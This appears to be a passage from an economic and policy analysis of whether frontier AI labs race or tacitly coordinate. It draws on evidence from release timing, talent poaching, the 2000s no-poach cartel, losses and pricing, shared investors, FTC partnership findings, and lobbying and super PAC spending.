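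Google DeepMind reported no comparable acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

DeepMind's trend stayed steady while OpenAI and Anthropic were launching more and more often. This is some evidence against a single cause that speeds up all labs at once, and against the idea that labs continually adjust their research to each other's launches. But a lab that was already racing as fast as it could would also show a steady trend.

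DeepMind's account soon changed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster launches. The two accounts could both be true if AI had only recently begun to help much, or if it had sped up launches more than capability.

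Anthropic provides stronger evidence that AI speeds up research. Its article *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this does not mean that research is eight times faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets an outside assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of the company's progress.

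That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence its writers found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid sharing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company's willingness to make the report less convincing to keep rivals from catching up is better evidence of rivalry in research than a statement that competition is intense. The removal also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much of Anthropic's speed comes from AI.

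### Finished models that wait

If labs were coordinating on restraint, they would hold back finished models and their launches would be delayed together. Both have happened, but launches can also be delayed together because labs are struggling with the same technical problem. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all fallen behind their projected schedules for new versions of their most expensive models. gw's account of OpenAI's difficulties with pretraining offers a simpler explanation than coordination for at least one of those delays.

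Labs hold back working models, at least for a time. Testers used GPT-5.2 for several weeks before its launch, and the OpenAI model that solved a Millennium Prize problem was still unreleased when the company revealed it in September 2026. A company may need the time for testing, or may lack the computing power to serve a new model to millions of customers, so neither case shows that a lab was waiting for its rivals to hold back too.

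The largest dataset on delayed launches covers releases that reached some countries later than others. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the European Union and 7 percent in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States.

GovAI, a research organisation, tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that was not ready. GovAI judged the causes from public sources, so it could have missed a private decision to wait for a rival.

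The delays were rarely long enough to keep Europeans from the best model of the day. The exception was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the company's European web app 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model, although European software developers could use it in their own products from the start. Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among models released to the general public from January to May 2026. GovAI suggests that delays declined because companies became better at complying with the law and regulators made the rules clearer, though stronger competition for European customers might also explain the decline.

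The data cover only models that a company had already released somewhere, so they do not measure how long labs keep finished models from everyone. They show that a launch date can depend on lawyers and regulators as well as researchers and rivals. Tests for coinciding launches should therefore use the date each model was first launched anywhere, since a European date may reflect a dispute over personal data.

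In 2026, labs increasingly released some models only to selected users. GovAI lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples. The two rivals restricted access at about the same time, which is parallel conduct, but a common cause is easy to find for the cybersecurity models, since skills that help defenders fix software can also help attackers break into it. Governments can also force companies to restrict access. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the widely available Fable model, and GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

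## Hiring, spending and shared investors

Labs that were tacitly coordinating to slow development would have little reason to pay record sums for researchers or to lose billions of dollars on computing power. Outsiders can observe hiring and spending more easily than research, because rivals complain about them, investors ask about them and companies announce the larger contracts.

### The contest for researchers

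In June 2025, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as $100 million and even larger annual pay. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) reported the remark, but PhilSTAR Life noted that Reuters could not verify it. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some new hires, not a signing bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* also cites a Bloomberg report of a $200 million package, spread over several years, for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models.

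Altman added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. By the end of the month Meta had hired four OpenAI researchers, according to *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025). Soon afterwards, Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* reported that Meta had hired eight in two weeks. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was "recalibrating" pay. Altman wrote in a memo quoted by Gizmodo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but he also said that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its whole research organisation. In December, Fortune (2025) reported Chen's claim that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports.

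Google also responded, giving some DeepMind researchers stock options that vest faster than usual. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, describes this as a tactic Google had to adopt because of pay packages at companies like Meta. These responses are better evidence of racing than high pay alone, because they show labs changing what they offer after a rival does. But a lab can match a rival's pay without changing the speed of its research.

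Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Amodei said on a podcast that the company would not compromise its "principles of fairness" to respond to individual offers (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic could probably refuse without losing many staff. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic retained a larger share of its staff than any other major AI company, and that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). The refusal is poor evidence that the companies were tacitly limiting pay, since Anthropic kept recruiting from its rivals.

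In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, joined Anthropic. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, also lists Eric Boyd, who had overseen the Microsoft computing infrastructure that served both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back from a start-up, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

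Anthropic lost people as well. Cat Wu, head of product for its coding tool Claude Code, moved to OpenAI in November, TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported. Labs also hire whole teams through licensing deals. Google agreed to pay the start-up Contextual AI roughly $100 million to license its technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

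The famous departures were part of a larger change, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired two for every one who left. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

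Rivalry between labs does not explain every researcher's move. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that researchers also weigh access to computing power and whether they trust a lab's leaders, and that the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could make new employees rich. Hiring from a rival doesn't add researchers to the industry in the short run, so a bidding war may raise pay much more than it speeds up research overall.

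Hiring from rivals does spread knowledge, and in Gan's model full sharing would end the race. But job moves spread it slowly and incompletely, and DeepMind tries to delay them. Former employees told Business Insider that people working on Gemini often had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and senior researchers up to a year, some of them on full pay. According to TechSpot, British law permits such non-compete clauses if they are reasonable, whereas California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, bans them. DeepMind can impose the clauses without any rival's help, so they suggest competition over research rather than a deal between labs.

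### The no-poach agreements of the 2000s

Silicon Valley companies have coordinated their hiring before, in a well-documented case. From about 2005 to 2009, Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm agreed, mostly in pairs, not to cold-call each other's employees. Employees who applied on their own could still be hired. Lucasfilm and Pixar also agreed to notify each other of job offers and not to improve an offer if the employee's current company countered it.

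A cold call can raise pay even for people who don't change jobs, because an engineer who learns what a rival would pay can ask for a rise, and colleagues can then do the same. The agreements removed much of this pressure on pay, and senior executives enforced them personally. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and a member of Apple's board, and Google dismissed the recruiter.

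The no-poaching agreements were much easier to police than a shared research slowdown would be. Employees often tell a manager when a rival approaches them, so a company soon learns that the rival has cheated, whereas a lab can hide a training run for months. The executives also knew each other well, and several served on or advised each other's boards. But Facebook stayed out of the agreements and kept recruiting from Google. In late 2010, Google raised salaries by 10 percent, partly to keep people from leaving.

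After an investigation, the US Department of Justice sued six of the companies in September 2010 and Lucasfilm that December. They settled without paying a fine and promised not to make such agreements for five years. Many of the incriminating emails became public only through a later lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 employees. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled that case for $20 million. The judge rejected the other four companies' offer of $324.5 million as too low, then approved $415 million in 2015. The total of $435 million came to about $6,800 per employee before legal fees. An expert for the employees had estimated their lost pay at about $3 billion, roughly seven times what the companies paid.

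No comparable agreement between frontier labs has come to light. The antitrust suit that Huamani reported in September 2026 alleges an agreement to slow AI development, not to hold down pay. Meta's offers and the responses from OpenAI and Google are strong evidence against a general agreement on hiring, because they are close to the opposite of what the earlier no-poach agreements produced. The job moves of 2026 do not by themselves rule out a no-poach agreement, since people could also change jobs under the earlier ones, and two labs could agree not to recruit from each other even while Meta recruited from both.

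The old case also shows that open rivalry in one area doesn't rule out coordination in another. Apple and Google were competing in smartphones while they avoided recruiting each other's engineers, which is a clear case of semicollusion.

### Losses, commitments and prices

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported that November. On that measure, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centres. That month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

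Companies that collude on price normally do so to make money, and companies that jointly restrain their research should save on computing. Losses of this size are therefore some evidence against both kinds of collusion. They are weaker evidence against research restraint than they seem, because an operating loss also includes the cost of serving customers, so a lab could slow its research and still lose money on every free user.

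A race between the labs easily explains their losses. Each lab buys computing power because it fears what will happen if its rivals have more, so together they overspend, like the firms in Loury's model.

But a lab with no rivals might also lose money if it expected its market to grow fast enough. OpenAI's quarterly costs, on the adjusted measure, were about $20.9 billion. If revenue tripled again, to $30 billion, it would make a profit unless its costs rose by more than 44 percent. Data centres take years to build, so even a monopolist that expected such growth would have to spend before the customers arrived.

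The losses could also reflect a bet on growth that the labs share. When one lab orders more computing, investors have more reason to expect enormous demand, which makes it easier for the other labs to raise money. All of them would then benefit from policies that provide cheap power and quick building permits, without having agreed on anything. Researchers can't distinguish this from racing using annual losses alone. They would need to know whether a lab increases its orders after a rival does, by more than its own customer growth would justify.

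Losses also depend on how a lab raises its money. Alphabet can pay for DeepMind out of profits from its other businesses. Kahn suggests that Alphabet may not need to lead, since its existing products reach billions of people and it can do well by roughly matching its rivals' technology. If so, its spending would still depend on what its rivals do, but the company would aim to keep up with them rather than lead.

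OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025. That November, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of its predecessor's price per token, the small unit of text labs use to bill software developers. Both cuts could reflect competition for customers, but OpenAI attributed its cut to a more efficient way of running the model, and even a monopolist lowers its price somewhat when its costs fall.

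Prices have also risen. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman declared the code red, and charged 40 percent more per token for it than for GPT-5.1. The cost of a finished task may have risen less, since a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job, but the release shows that a company can respond urgently to a rival without cutting its price.

Open-weight models limit how much the leading labs could gain by colluding on price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared open and closed models on sets of tests for successive generations. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the next generation, kept its lead for only 4.8 months. They also describe labs resetting customers' usage limits, which effectively lowers the price. Still, they prefer Anthropic's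 Claude Fable 5 for their own work to an open model that scores higher on their tests, so a leading lab can charge somewhat more for a product that works better in practice.

Microsoft evidently believes the labs have some power over prices. According to Kahn, it became alarmed at how much OpenAI and Anthropic could charge, launched cheaper models of its own and considered hosting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Scarce computing power or better products could explain high prices without coordination. The labs would also struggle to keep a collusive price because, as Microsoft's response shows, their largest distributors can become competitors.

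### The investors that labs share

Microsoft was competing with companies in which it owned shares. Such ties are common across most of the industry. The older figures in the table come from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and the later ones from the companies' own announcements. Several figures are upper limits or depend on conditions, and investors have kept adding money, so the table is a better guide to who is tied to whom than to what each stake is worth now.

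| Lab | Investor | Investment | Purchases from the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $13.75 billion by October 2024; about 27 percent of the company in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | $38 billion of cloud services, agreed in November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |
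| Anthropic | Amazon | $8 billion by November 2024 | At least $4 billion of cloud services |
| Anthropic | Google | $2.55 billion by the end of 2023 | At least $3 billion of cloud services |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |

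Nvidia also joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI in January 2026, so it has invested in three of the four leading labs. Google is the only company that both runs one of the four and owns part of another.

### How common ownership can soften competition

Suppose that an investor owns a share *a* of lab A and a share *b* of lab B. Lab A is considering a move that would increase its own value by *G* and reduce lab B's by *L*. The move is worth

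*aG* − *bL*

to the investor, who will want it only if *G* / *L* is greater than *b* / *a*. If a cheaper subscription would gain A $60 million and cost B $100 million, someone who owned shares only in A would favour it. An investor with 20 percent of A and 10 percent of B would still gain $2 million. An investor with 20 percent of each would lose $8 million and would prefer A to leave its price alone. Nobody has to make an agreement for this to matter. It is enough that A's managers know what their shareholders want and act on it.

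If an investor held equal shares in every lab in Gan's model, it would gain nothing when one lab won the prize instead of another, and it would bear the danger that each lab creates for the rest. If that investor also controlled all the labs, it would choose the much slower and safer common rule.

Real investors have much less control. Press reports cited by the FTC describe Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic as non-voting. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, although one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. A lab's founders and staff usually own shares in that lab alone, so they gain from beating a rival even when an outside investor does not.

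Evidence from other industries is disputed. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared shareholders raised US airline fares by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone later reexamined the data and concluded that the correlation between shared ownership and fares came from differences in airlines' market shares, not their ownership.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the two labs launched models more often than any other lab in early 2026 and hired each other's staff. If shared investors were holding the labs back, these two should compete less fiercely than other pairs. They might have competed even harder with no shared investors, but any restraint has been too weak to show in what they do.

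### What the FTC found in the contracts

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents that the companies submitted up to September 2024. The staff's report removes or obscures most of the details showing which partnership had which terms. This matters because a term that would be harmless between a lab and a company that only supplies cloud computing could be a serious problem between Anthropic and Google.

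Staff found some evidence that these investments could reduce competition. The executives of one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. A company that thinks this way may not build a rival model, which would leave the industry with one fewer serious competitor. But one cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and all three investors kept developing models.

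Information about rivals also passed through the partnerships. At least one investor could see a lab's revenue from selling direct access to its models, and its number of customers. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One investor described the partnership as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. At least one lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on the investor's cloud, so the investor would have to know about a launch in advance. Tacit coordination depends on seeing what rivals do, so terms like these would make it easier if they applied to Google. Knowing what it had to beat would also help Google race.

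Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said in an FTC press release that the partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two commissioners disagreed with the part of the report that discusses such effects. Their *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) calls that part speculation from a quick study of three partnerships and advises readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". They still voted to publish the report and valued what it revealed about how the partnerships work. The staff had also written that the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the study. The contract terms are good evidence of what investors could learn and influence, but nobody has shown that investors used that information or influence to slow a lab down.

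### Why investors may want more speed

Most of the investors in the table earn money from the labs as suppliers as well as shareholders. A cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab spends much of the money on that company's services, which FTC staff call "circular spending." Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it, according to the published figures.

A supplier that owns part of a lab can profit from spending that harms the lab. Suppose Microsoft owned 27 percent of a lab and kept 40 cents of every dollar of cloud services it sold. If the lab bought another $1 billion of those services from Microsoft and got nothing useful from them, Microsoft would lose $270 million as a shareholder and earn $400 million as a supplier. Such an investor gains even from a wasted purchase whenever its profit margin on the sale exceeds its share of the lab. Nvidia has reported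 gross margins above 70 percent and owns only a small part of each lab, so it gains from almost anything that leads the labs to buy more chips.

This works only if the supplier could not have sold the same computing to someone else. In October 2024 Amazon said that nearly every company had more demand for AI than capacity to meet it. During such a shortage, a cloud company loses little if one lab slows down, because other customers will take its place. It would have much more reason to press for speed if it had built a lot of capacity and demand then fell short. One cloud company reasoned internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the equipment or use it itself, but that would be hardest to do when demand was weak.

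Investors also had their own reasons to hurry. One cloud company wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it risked missing the chance to learn how to build and run AI applications. It invested in a lab partly to keep up with other cloud companies, so the labs' investors were racing each other too. But a supplier with shares in several labs does best when all of them keep expanding, and doesn't need any particular one to win. Of the explanations for the labs' speed, this interest in shared expansion fits coordination on growth best. The investors' interest in expansion is clear from the contracts, but any pressure they put on the labs to go faster would have been private.

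## Lobbying and political spending

Much of the AI industry's political activity is public, unlike any pressure that investors put on the labs. Companies comment on bills under their own names, and super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on US elections, must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. These records are the best available test of whether the labs coordinate on growth.

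### The case for a shared interest

According to the AI Now Institute, American AI companies benefit greatly when politicians see an arms race between the United States and China. A government that wants its companies to win will give them contracts and subsidies. It will also hesitate to restrain them, because anyone who asks for stricter rules appears to be harming the nation. If a company later gets into financial trouble, officials may decide it is too strategically important to let fail.

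Industry groups have used this argument since the mid-2010s. AI Now found it in campaigns against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. Companies then mainly wanted to avoid government intervention. By 2025 the argument was also used to support direct public investment, subsidies and limits on chip exports, and OpenAI had argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security.

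AI companies also changed how they talked about regulation. In 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against a California safety bill that AI Now considers narrow. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes many other ways the industry influences its own rules. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the most common is "narrative capture", in which companies first describe a rule as unnecessary, excessive or obsolete, making it easier to demand its removal later.

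This is good evidence that the companies share an interest but weak evidence that they act together, because an argument that works will spread without anyone planning it. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China, and start to insist that American companies must succeed. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft, which also reported Andreessen's remark, that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much "because it works".

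### How companies promoted a race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest history of the argument. It draws on a forthcoming academic paper its writer co-wrote with Hashim, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Coleman Snell. Fear of losing to China took hold in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

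Fear of falling behind China has been used to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, it was a reason to limit exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that a commission chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had helped to prepare. President Trump's administration used it to defend removing rules at home. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision by pointing to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

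Companies also cited competition with China to oppose state laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the state's safety bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and the project's chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

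*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry and linked unrestricted development to American values, and that several senators later repeated this link.

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, with at least one in every policy proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Google's comments described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide, and argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against serious regulation becomes almost irresistible.

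Companies that agree there is a race with China can still lobby against each other about how to win it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive rejected the claim that state regulation would hand China the lead. He wrote that the real danger was selling China chips that it could not make itself. Nvidia, which makes those chips, says that America wins by selling its technology abroad. Six weeks after Amodei's statement, in December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to the Senate under the title *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Chhabra had previously worked in the Biden White House, and Transformer names him among the officials connected with the chip controls.

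Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

### A race between labs and a race between states

The race that might explain the pace of frontier AI is between companies, most of them American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that these companies are racing each other to AGI, and that a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's similar conclusion that US-associated actors almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence.

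The distinction between racing other American labs and racing China matters because a law can end the first race without affecting the second. If a law made every lab in the United States wait six months before each major training run, no American lab would fall behind another. A lab that hurried only because of its American rivals would lose nothing, and its leaders might be relieved. Opponents who argued against the law on racing grounds would need to point to a rival it doesn't bind, most obviously China.

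China's published plans give this argument limited support. Transformer notes that the main national strategy, known as AI+, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

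However, public plans are poor evidence of what a government might do in secret. Chinese companies also compete with American labs for customers, whatever their government intends, so a law that slowed only the American labs would help the Chinese companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China may feel forced to race if it believes the United States is racing, so the story of a race could become self-fulfilling.

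The argument that regulation would let Chinese companies catch up is much less convincing against rules that barely slow a lab down, such as a law requiring large developers to publish their safety procedures. A lab that invokes China against such a law probably has another reason to oppose it, such as the expense or the prospect of stricter rules later.

### Positions on particular laws

The frontier labs were already divided in 2024 over California's SB 1047, the first American bill that might have delayed a launch. It would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his company xAI. Anthropic initially opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that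 it was not certain. AI Now regards this response as foot-dragging. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The next dispute was over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. In their comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Google both asked for relief from state rules. Some Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei opposed it because it would have stopped the states from acting and put no federal rule in place. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025.

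California replaced SB 1047 with the milder SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported it and says it proposed an early version of the exemption. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. That would have reduced OpenAI's paperwork but left it with some duties, so the two labs disagreed more about tactics than about what the law should require.

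New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and repeated that they would prefer a federal law. OpenAI's president was meanwhile helping to fund a campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is weak evidence of support for the law, because the duties apply anyway and signing makes it easier to show compliance. AI Now reports growing pressure to soften how officials apply the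 Act, without changing its text.

The labs' part in a lobbying campaign can be hard to identify. In Colorado, legislators removed a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and compulsory impact assessments from the state's AI law. More than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked on it, according to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026). But insurers, landlords and employers use the systems such a law covers, and they had their own reasons to fight it.

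Federal proposals changed quickly in 2026. On 20 March the White House urged Congress to override state laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state laws too, but it would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according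 to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A lab could back the White House's version of preemption to escape regulation, or the Senate's version to get stricter regulation that also bound its rivals, so support for preemption alone reveals little about its motives. By late November, technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for a single set of rules, while Congress considered a federal minimum standard.

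### Two political networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First started a few months later to counter it. It supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, and that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

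Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. Donors build a huge fund, then use it to help friendly candidates and punish hostile ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). A well-publicised defeat can frighten politicians in other districts, so the fund may influence votes in races where it spends nothing.

The table gives the main dated sums, which come from Stan, Sledge and Transformer.

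| Date | Who paid | Sum | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia; Altman personally | $1 million each | Trump's inauguration fund |
| 2025–26 election cycle | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million each | Leading the Future |
| Reported July 2026 | Dario Amodei personally | $1 million | Public First's super PAC network |
| Reported July 2026 | Anthropic | $20 million | A nonprofit linked to Public First, not for use in elections |
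| Primary, June 2026 | Leading the Future | More than $8.1 million | Against Alex Bores in New York |
| Primary, June 2026 | Public First | About $15 million | For Bores |
| General election, November 2026 | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | For Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) combines donations from both sides and finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The total is a fair measure of how much money the industry put into politics, but it is misleading as evidence that the industry acted as a unit. Sledge calculated from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, on the Bores race, where they supported opposite sides. Bond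 and McDaniel's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes the spending as a reflection of the industry's political fault lines, which fits these figures better than a picture of a united industry.

The political donors only partly overlap with the frontier labs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his own money to Leading the Future, and OpenAI can support a law that the network opposes. Andreessen and Horowitz, who also fund the network, invest in many start-ups, so it represents venture capital at least as much as the frontier labs. Anthropic gave $20 million as a company to a nonprofit but barred it from spending the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use the donation for its other work and spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

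Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Graham lost too. By then the networks had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These failures are not evidence against coordination on growth, because that claim is about what the labs try to do, whether or not they succeed.

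A stricter test, drawn from Olson's theory, is whether several labs shared the cost of a campaign that none would have funded alone. Leading the Future doesn't pass this test, because its best-known donors come from one lab, OpenAI, and its investors. A policy that protected OpenAI's growth could easily be worth more to them than they gave.

### Where the labs agree

The labs' lobbying positions are most alike on electricity and data centres. The AI Now Institute says AI leaders have lobbied for an enormous expansion of power supplies. In 2024 technology lobbyists joined fossil fuel companies in supporting a Senate bill to speed up permits for energy projects. According to AI Now, OpenAI had threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government did not give it enough support.

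Anthropic agrees with its rivals here. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that the company supported Trump's efforts to expand energy supplies and had publicly praised the AI Action Plan, which calls for faster approval of AI infrastructure and discourages state regulation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

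OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all prefer one federal standard to many state laws, but they may want quite different standards. Leading the Future hopes for a light national rule, while Anthropic supports state laws until Congress passes a rule it considers adequate.

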